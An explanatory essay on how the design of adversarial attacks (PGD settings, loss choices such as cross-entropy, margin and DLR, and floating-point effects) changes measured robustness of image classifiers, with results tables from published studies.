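# How the design of an adversarial attack changes measured robustness

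## What an attack measures and which choices it contains

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a change too small to notice that makes an image classifier mislabel it. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it stays correct under such changes. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the model. They run an optimization algorithm that searches for a change to each test image that causes an error, and they count the images for which it finds none. This count also depends on the quality of the search, and a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is.

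### The threat model

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes used in much of this research, consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier returns one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a typical definition of an adversarial example. If the model classifies an image x correctly, a second image z is an adversarial example when the model gives z a different class, z is a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation bound.

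Researchers usually measure the change to an image with one of two distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For CIFAR-10 the usual bounds are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, set for their public leaderboard of robust models. The two bounds allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length about 1.7, far outside the l2 bound, while the l2 bound lets an attacker move one value by 0.5, which the l-infinity bound forbids. A robustness figure measured with one distance and one bound, ε, is therefore little guide to robustness under others.

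The bound also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can be robust to that attack.

The last part of an attack's design is what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient of any output with respect to the input. The allowed changes and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model, and an attack counts against a defense only if it stays within the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a defense that is claimed to withstand l2 changes of up to 1.5 but is broken by a small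 l-infinity change. That result is useful, but it doesn't refute the claim.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as not robust, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

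Checking every allowed change is hard. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network becomes linear, and a standard solver can determine whether some allowed change flips the prediction. But n units can have 2ⁿ combinations to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their own solver rules out most of the combinations in practice, and they used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which are far smaller than image classifiers.

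Solvers have since improved a great deal but have not closed the gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The team that proposed vision transformers as a test in the competition made them usable by cutting the networks to two or three layers and setting ε at 1/255, an eighth of the usual bound. A solver gets no points for an instance if it runs out of time.

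*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) evaluates a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with ε at 8/255. The network had 41.62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, but a modern verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified 0.0% of the first 500 test images. Failure to certify an image does not prove that an attack on it would succeed, so the network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. A second network, trained to be easy to verify, had 36.80% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known almost exactly, although the two figures cover different numbers of images. However, this network classifies only 55.13% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.16% for the first.

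For most networks that people want to use, then, robustness has to be measured with attacks. If an attack succeeds, the altered image proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can check it. If the attack fails, there may still be an adversarial example that it missed. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) therefore describes an attack's result as a lower bound on the model's error rate. This makes it an upper bound on robust accuracy.

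Suppose a model classifies all of 100 test images correctly when nobody touches them. For 40 images no allowed change alters the prediction; for the other 60 some change does. The true robust accuracy is 40%. Now run an attack that misses a third of the breakable images. It breaks 40 and misses 20, and the evaluator, who sees 60 images still standing, reports 60%. In general, for a model with perfect ordinary accuracy,

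measured robust accuracy = true value + (1 − true value) × miss rate

which here is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. The same miss rate would lift a model with a true value of 90% by only about three points, and a model with a true value of zero by 33. Weak attacks flatter weak models most. If the miss rate were the same for every model, the ranking would at least survive, but there is no reason to expect that, since some models are much harder to search than others.

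*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this reasoning from images to language models and adds an argument for white-box testing. Such a test overestimates robustness in the true worst case, but it should underestimate robustness against attackers who know less.

### From one gradient step to a loop

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each input may move by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every one of them by the full ε, in the direction that the sign of its weight dictates. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays tiny, so an image with thousands of values offers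 plenty of room. For a neural network they treated the training loss L as if it were linear around the image x with true label y, and obtained the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

For logistic regression, this one-step change is exactly the worst possible one. For a deep network it is an approximation, which is good only where the loss is nearly linear across the whole allowed set. In 2014 it raised one network's error on handwritten digits to 89.4%, with ε at 0.25. But the attack was designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and a network that withstands it may still be fooled by a more careful search.

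The natural repair is to take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the attack moves the point back in. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the loss goes up), and most attacks on image classifiers with white-box access are versions of it:

```
repeat R times:
    pick a starting point x[0] in the allowed set
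    for k = 0, 1, ..., K-1:
        g      = gradient of the loss at x[k]
        x[k+1] = project( x[k] + stepsize * direction(g) )
        stop early if the stopping rule says so
    return one of the points visited
```

The loop leaves nine things open.

- Start: where the search begins, at the original image or at a random point near it.
- Loss: what the search pushes upward, for instance cross-entropy (minus the log of the true class's probability) or the margin loss (highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit).
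- Target: whether any wrong class will do, or the search heads for a particular one.
- Gradient step: how the gradient becomes a direction, by taking its sign, rescaling it, or feeding it to an optimizer such as Adam.
- Step size: how far each step goes, whether fixed, on a schedule, or self-adjusting as in Auto-PGD (APGD).
- Projection: how a stray point returns; for l-infinity, by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
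- Stopping rule: how many steps the search gets, and whether it ends at the first misclassification.
- Iterate returned: which of the visited points the evaluator checks, the last or the best.
- Repeats: how many restarts each image gets.

The evaluator wants to know whether the model errs, but this yes-or-no function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and cannot guide the search. The attack instead maximizes a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A search can increase the surrogate loss without ever reaching a wrong class. It can also reach a wrong class and then return to the correct one, so an attack that returns only the last point can discard a success.

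People often make these choices by habit. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report that the popular default at the time, sign steps on the cross-entropy with a fixed step size of around ε/10, often gave reasonable results. But for every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year, some other setting worked better.

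### Adversarial training and two much-attacked models

Adversarial training uses the same loop as a defense. Each training round attacks the current batch of images, then updates the weights to help the model classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a two-level problem: find the weights that minimize the average, over the data, of the highest loss any allowed change can cause. The attack approximates that highest loss.

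The choice of training attack matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and one-step adversarial images, and the error under the same one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used their own networks and larger perturbation bounds, and found that models trained on one-step attacks overfit to the narrow set of images the attack produced and had no robustness to PGD. They therefore trained with PGD, using seven steps of 2/255 from a random start on CIFAR-10.

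Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% by changing the attack's loss and targets.

The other regularly tested defense is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its training objective has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on the attacked version, with a weight that sets the balance between them. The CIFAR-10 model scored 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under twenty-step PGD with more weight on the second term, and 88.64% and 49.14% with less.

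Zhang and colleagues ran other attacks on the more robust of these two models. The table shows their results with the later one from Gowal and colleagues, all at ε = 0.031.

| Attack on the TRADES model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | 81.58% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| Gradient-sign steps with momentum | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
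| Gowal and colleagues' attack | 53.07% |

Every row is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much use. Running the same PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered the bound by 0.18 points, whereas changing the loss and the choice of targets lowered it by more than three.

By 2021, testing a new l-infinity attack on the Mądry and TRADES models had become common, as Croce and colleagues noted. They cautioned that after so many evaluations on the same few networks, some attacks may have become fitted to them.

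### Gradient masking

Both models were at least reasonable to search, but some models are not. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can be accidental or deliberate. For example, when a model's softmax output saturates, its loss and gradient can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other causes, including operations without a usable derivative and randomness inside the model.

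An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one without, so if an attack that only queries the model beats PGD, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The RobustBench leaderboard avoids some of these problems by excluding randomized models and models whose gradients are generally zero.

The problem persists even though it is now better understood. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss surface of a recent defense and found it covered in spikes where gradient descent can get stuck. Switching off the model's random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained.

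## Cross-entropy as an attack objective

Developers usually train an image classifier by minimizing its cross-entropy loss. The simplest attack changes the image to make this loss as high as possible. Standard PGD does this, and attacks on language models use the same loss on tokens.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can fail on some models because the computer can't calculate the gradient accurately enough for the attack to follow it. On others the gradient is accurate, but the model still correctly classifies the image with the highest cross-entropy.

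### The gradient

Write z_i for the logit of class i, y for the true class, and p_i for the softmax probability exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Then

```
CE(x, y) = -log p_y = -z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

To get the gradient with respect to the image, differentiate the two parts. The first gives minus the gradient of z_y. In the second, the derivative of the log-sum with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. Collecting the terms for the true class gives

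```
∇CE = (p_y - 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i
```

The first term pushes the true class's logit down. The others push each rival's logit up, in proportion to the probability the rival already has. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the same gradient can also be written as

```
∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i - z_y)
```

Each term narrows the gap between the true class and one other class. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, which is 0.1 when the model is 90% confident in the true class and one millionth when it is 99.9999% confident. In exact arithmetic, this shrinking wouldn't weaken an l-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. But computers round numbers, and rounding can flip an entry's sign or turn the entry into zero.

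### Large logits

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (10, 8, 1), where the true class comes first. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 doesn't change any of the model's decisions. The table shows the weights in the gradient when they are calculated in single precision, the 32-bit number format that most attacks use.

| Logits | Weight on true class (p_y − 1) | Weight on second class | Weight on third class |
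|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 1) | −0.119 | 0.119 | 0.0001 |
| (100, 80, 10) | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| (1000, 800, 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the true class's probability is about 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision keeps only about seven significant digits, so this rounds to exactly 1, and the true class's weight in the gradient, which is this probability minus 1, becomes 0. Single precision can still represent the rival's weight of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The attack therefore raises the rival's logit without accounting for the true class's. Suppose that brightening some pixel raises the rival's logit by 1 and the true class's by 3. The attack should darken the pixel, but it follows the computed gradient and brightens it, which increases the true class's lead over the rival.

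In the third row, the rival's weight should be about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can represent. Every weight rounds to zero, which makes this a case of gradient masking.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that this total failure begins when the gap between the two highest logits reaches about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single and 744.4 in double. In single precision, the true class's weight already disappears at a gap of about 16.6, so between 16.6 and 103.3 an attack follows only the remaining half of the gradient.

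Croce and Hein showed the effect on a real model, a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues presented in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original logits, nearly every entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant alone gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

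The constant has to be so large because the gaps between this network's top two logits are large. Yu and Xu plotted these gaps and found values in the thousands and tens of thousands. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still far above the threshold of 103, whereas dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10.

This causes a large error in measured robustness. The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. In Croce and Hein's main evaluation, its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so a later evaluator using a standard attack could have credited the network with far more robustness than its developers did.

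### Rescaling the logits during the attack

If the scale of the logits is the problem, the attack can set the scale itself. Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE (for minimizing the impact of floating-point errors), is ordinary cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

```
MIFPE(z, y) = CE(T · z / Δ, y)
```

Here Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and T is set to about 1. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates. Before each step, the attack rescales the logits so that the top two are 1 apart. All three rows of the table above become (5, 4, 0.5) and give the same gradient direction. On the Atzmon network, robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with plain cross-entropy and 40.06% with MIFPE.

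MIFPE also helped on models whose logits are far from the threshold. For the TRADES model, the gap never exceeds about 10, but accuracy was 55.21% under the cross-entropy attack and 53.22% under MIFPE. Yu and Xu attribute this to ordinary rounding. In a two-class problem computed in half precision, they found that the gradient's relative error was smallest with T near 1 and rose on both sides. The attack on the TRADES model followed roughly the same pattern, and was stronger where this error was smaller.

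Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how to scale the logits so that rounding should distort the gradient least. Let c be the factor that multiplies the logits. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes has the coefficient c(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling. They assume that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, 2⁻²³ in single precision, so the worst relative error is smallest where the coefficient is largest. The coefficient is small when c is small, and also when c is large, because 1 − p₁ falls exponentially as c grows. The best setting, t\*, lies in between and depends on the logits, so the new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates it at every step and uses it in place of T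 = 1.

With two classes, the coefficient is proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ). This peaks at t ≈ 1.28, where it is only about 4% higher than at t = 1, so the earlier setting was already close to the best one. The results are consistent with this. The table shows robust accuracy after 100 steps of untargeted PGD, next to the RobustBench leaderboard figure, which comes from a much longer combination of attacks. MMA training is another variant of adversarial training.

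| Model | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon network, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Compared with cross-entropy, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 39 points on the Atzmon network and by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other fourteen CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity tests. It never improved on MIFPE by as much as 0.2 points, and on ImageNet it did slightly worse. Yu and Xu's original runs of MIFPE, which reduced the step size on a different schedule, reached 53.22% on TRADES and 40.06% on the Atzmon network, both a little better than T-MIFPE. Differences this small could easily come from the schedule. On the MMA model, even the best scale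 left robust accuracy more than seven points too high.

I would be wary of the rounding explanation for models like TRADES.

Yu and Xu repeated their test of this model in half, single and double precision, and the measured robustness hardly changed. Double precision carries about nine more significant digits than single, so if rounding were misdirecting the attack, the switch to double should have made cross-entropy clearly stronger. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision does not solve the problem. The result also suggests that the scale of the logits matters here for some reason other than rounding.

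### Small logits

Label smoothing also makes cross-entropy attacks look weak by shrinking the logits. It lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to 1 − s during training and divides s equally among the other classes. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way on clean images only and attacked it with ε = 0.03. They compared it with networks from ordinary and adversarial training. The last row shows SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients, which they ran on 1,000 images.

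| Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0% | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Under a ten-step attack, label smoothing seems to give almost as much robustness as adversarial training, with almost no extra computation. Most of that robustness disappears under a longer attack. It also didn't carry over to other datasets. Under the same ten-step attack, accuracy with label smoothing was 0.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 4.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

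Underflow can't be what slows the attack, because label smoothing cut the range of the logits from about 20 to about 1.2. With ten classes and s = 0.75, the training target is 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. That is a ratio of 3, so the ideal gap between the logits is log 3, or about 1.1, which is close to the observed range. When the model's outputs are near this target, the cross-entropy gradient gives the nine other classes nearly the same weight, and the attack pushes towards all of them at once. This may partly explain the slowdown, though Summers and Dinneen could not identify the mechanism.

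### The highest loss need not be an error

Pushing towards several rivals at once can defeat an attack even with perfect arithmetic and an exhaustive search. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a small example. The input has two numbers, and the three logits are

```
z_1 = -x_2,   z_2 = -x_1,   z_3 = x_1
```

The original input is (0, −1), which has logits (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

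Increasing x_2 lowers the true class's logit. Changing x_1 raises one rival class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, and because the two rivals start equally probable, their terms in the gradient cancel. The cross-entropy gradient therefore points along x_2, and the attack follows it to (0, −0.2). This point maximizes the loss over the allowed set, so more steps or restarts wouldn't find a higher loss. The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the model still classifies the input correctly.

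An attack can instead maximize the margin of one other class over the true class. For class 3, the best perturbation is diagonal, about 0.57 in each coordinate. The logits become roughly (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model predicts class 3. The cross-entropy at this adversarial example is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 that the attack on cross-entropy reached.

| Objective | Final logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
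|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | class 1, correct |
| Margin | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | class 3, wrong |

The loss leads the attack away from errors, although an attack that checks every point it visits might still find one by chance, for instance from a random start.

Cross-entropy is a good training loss because it is high whenever the model is wrong. When the model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. Any image with a loss below 0.69 is therefore classified correctly. An attacker needs the reverse guarantee, that a high enough loss means the model is wrong, and cross-entropy provides it only above log K, where K is the number of classes. Above log K, the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. With ten classes, log K is 2.30, and the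 model may be right or wrong when the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30. With two classes, both thresholds are 0.69, so there is no such range.

This problem can get worse as the number of classes grows. Robey and colleagues compare two outputs. The first spreads the probability almost evenly across the classes, with the true class slightly ahead, so the prediction is correct. The second splits it almost equally between the true class and a single rival that is slightly ahead, so the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.11 in the first output gives a loss of 2.21, while a probability of 0.49 in the second gives a loss of 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the first output, even though only the second is an error.

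By contrast, the highest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists, ties aside. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier, but the result concerns the exact maximum, which a gradient search on a neural network may not reach.

The scale of the logits also affects this problem. If we double the logits in the example, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the maximum of the cross-entropy moves to a change of about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image, both of which cause misclassification. Larger logits concentrate the gradient on the wrong class with the largest logit, so cross-entropy behaves more like a margin loss.

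This is a plausible reason for MIFPE's gains on models without underflow. Suppose an attack has brought the logits to (2, 1.9, 1.5), with the true class still just ahead. Of the weight on the wrong classes, plain cross-entropy puts 60% on the second class and 40% on the third. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, which raises the second class's share to 98%. The explanation also fits one of Yu and Xu's largest improvements. On a defense called hypersphere embedding, whose top two logits are less than 1 apart, robust accuracy was 61.43% under cross-entropy and 53.85% under MIFPE.

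One of their experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. They scaled the TRADES model's logits so that underflow removed all but a chosen number of them from the gradient, and the attack grew stronger as more logits remained. They infer that ignoring some of the logits, as margin losses do, weakens an attack. But keeping more logits in the gradient required a smaller scale, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of logits from the effect of the scale.

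Cross-entropy is still useful, particularly against models with a random component. Such a model may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so an image that only just crosses the decision boundary may not fool it again. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomized defenses, robust accuracy was lower when APGD used cross-entropy than when it used the DLR loss, a rescaled margin. In one test, it was 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR.

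## Margin losses, scale-free losses and mixtures

In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested cross-entropy against six other objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack has no perturbation bound. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model predict a chosen target class, by minimizing

```
size of δ + c · f(x + δ)
```

Here f is the objective, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each case they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimization steps per value. The table shows the results for randomly chosen target classes. The average size of the change includes only successful attacks.

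| Objective | Success rate | Average Euclidean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Log of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst objectives and call cross-entropy the worst, but their results support only part of this. Cross-entropy comes last among the four objectives that always succeeded, with changes about 25% larger than those of the logit margin. Three objectives based on probabilities failed about half the time, which is arguably worse. The largest gaps also involve these three. With another method of keeping pixel values valid, the average change was 15.06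 for the probability margin and 3.41 for the logit margin.

They attribute the differences to the constant c. On a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the original image and 1/2 at the closest adversarial example. The search therefore doesn't leave the original image unless c is around a million. After that, such a large c makes the size of the change negligible, and the search takes the fastest route to the target instead of the shortest. The logit margin changes at a steadier rate, so a single value of c works throughout the search.

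This account fits the probability-based objectives better than it fits cross-entropy. When an attack lowers the cross-entropy of a target class, the gradient's weight on the target's logit is 1 minus the target's probability, which is close to 1 at the original image. The log of the target's probability should behave the same way, and as an objective it did nearly as well as the logit margin. The printed formulas don't make clear how that objective differed from cross-entropy.

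PGD with a fixed perturbation bound has no c to set, so the explanation doesn't apply to it, but the logit margin still carried over to PGD.

### The margin loss

For an untargeted attack, the margin loss is

```
margin(x, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i - z_y
```

The margin loss is negative when the true class has the highest logit and positive when another class does, so raising it above zero is the same as causing an error.

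The gradient of the margin loss is ∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the strongest rival class. Both terms have full weight however confident the model is, so high confidence doesn't make the gradient vanish. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with unusually large logits, using 100 steps of APGD. The network's robust accuracy was 19.12% with cross-entropy and 0.10% with the margin loss.

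The margin still depends on the scale of the logits. For the logits (10, 8, 1), with the true class first, the margin is 8 − 10 = −2. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes it to −200. This doesn't affect an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient, but it matters when an attack uses the size of the gradient, or when it adds the margin to another term, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. Croce and Hein also warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient.

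### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that, like the classifier's decisions, doesn't depend on the scale of the logits or on a constant added to all of them. The margin is a difference between two logits, so an added constant already cancels. To cancel a multiplier as well, they divide by a second difference:

```
DLR(x, y) = (max_{i≠y} z_i - z_y) / (z_(1) - z_(3))
```

Here z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three highest logits, in descending order. For logits (10, 8, 1), the DLR loss is −2/9, or about −0.22. For (1000, 800, 100), it is −200/900, which is the same.

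The denominator needs a third class. If it used the second-highest logit instead, the loss would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image and would have no gradient. (The targeted version uses the fourth-highest logit too.)

Dividing by the second difference also changes the direction of the attack. While the model is still correct, the gradient of the DLR loss points along

```
∇z_(2) - (1 - r) ∇z_(1) - r ∇z_(3),   where r = (z_(1) - z_(2)) / (z_(1) - z_(3))
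```

For logits (10, 8, 1), r is 2/9. The attack raises the runner-up with weight 1, lowers the true class with weight 7/9, and lowers the third class with weight 2/9. It therefore favors points where the runner-up's logit has reached the true class's and the third logit is much lower. Lowering the third logit from 1 to 0 raises the loss from −0.22 to −0.20 without bringing the model closer to an error. Near the decision boundary, r approaches zero, and the DLR and margin losses give almost the same direction.

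They differ most when the runner-up and the third class are nearly tied, because r is then close to 1 and the DLR loss mostly separates those two classes, giving little weight to the true class.

The choice between the margin loss and the DLR loss matters little on most models, but across the 43 models that Croce and Hein tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

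### Imbalanced gradients

The margin's gradient has two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attack can fail when one part is much larger and points the wrong way. In the paper's illustration, the input is a single number that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's slowly, so the margin shifts toward an error and the attack goes to +2, where the model is still correct. Moving left would have raised the rival's logit enough to cause an error.

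For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the margin decomposition attack uses only one part of the margin, alternating between the rival's logit and the true class's logit from one restart to the next. The other 80 steps use the full margin. The table compares its results on five CIFAR-10 models with those of other untargeted attacks and of AutoAttack. The first four models were trained with variants of adversarial training.

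| Model | Margin | DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral training | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible training | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.54% |

On adversarial interpolation, the margin loss overstates robust accuracy by at least 36 points. Margin decomposition removes most of this error, but more than 8 points remain.

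Some of the improvement comes from the step size rather than the loss. Margin decomposition starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound, and Ma and colleagues found that large first steps made it clearly stronger. Their comparison of losses in 20-step PGD isolates the effect of the loss better because it uses a single step size. In that comparison, raising the rival's logit alone worked better than using the full margin on each of the first four models, but worse on a model from standard adversarial training.

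Label smoothing seems to be one cause, because it trains a network to give all the wrong classes similar scores, which can leave their logits with small gradients. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Three of the four affected models in the table also use smoothed or altered labels.

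This may also be why the DLR loss does so much better than the margin loss on these models. The misleading part of the margin gradient comes from the true class. If the wrong classes have similar logits, r is close to 1, and the DLR gradient gives the true class little weight.

The usual checks for gradient masking miss the problem. On all four models, PGD beat a one-step attack, and it succeeded on every image when the perturbation bound was removed. The gradient-free attack SPSA did no better than PGD, but it also has to optimize a loss. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the two-stage loss from margin decomposition, its success rate on adversarial interpolation rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. An evaluator who adds a gradient-free attack but keeps the same loss could therefore still overestimate robustness.

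More computation helps only a little. With 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD still left adversarial interpolation with 70.70% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images.

Ma and colleagues also measure imbalance. They take the pixels where the two parts of the gradient disagree, add up the gradient separately for the pixels that each part dominates, and divide the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a sign that an evaluation may be wrong, but it doesn't predict by how much. One model had a higher ratio than the model trained with sensible training, yet its accuracy was only about four points lower under margin decomposition than under PGD.

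### Heading for the wrong class

The margin loss considers only one rival at a time, and the current runner-up may not be the easiest class to reach. Take a model with three classes and one input x, which starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −1 and 1:

```
z_true = 1,   z_B = 0.5 + 0.4x,   z_C = 0.3 - 0.9x
```

At the start B is the runner-up, so the margin loss moves x to the right. At x = 1, B is only 0.9 and the model is still correct. If the attack had moved x to the left, C would have reached 1.2 and caused an error. The DLR loss also moves x to the right, because this raises B and lowers C.

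An attack using cross-entropy finds the error here. The gradient of the loss weights both rivals by their probabilities, and it points left because C's logit is much steeper. In Robey and colleagues' example, the margin loss succeeded where cross-entropy failed.

In a neural network, the runner-up class can also change from one step to the next. The margin's gradient then changes direction abruptly, and following it may undo some of the earlier progress.

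Schwinn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks reach only a few wrong classes. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models using the DLR loss, and most errors were within pairs such as cat and dog, or car and truck. An attack could target every class in turn, but the computation grows with the number of classes. Several methods instead vary the loss within a single run.

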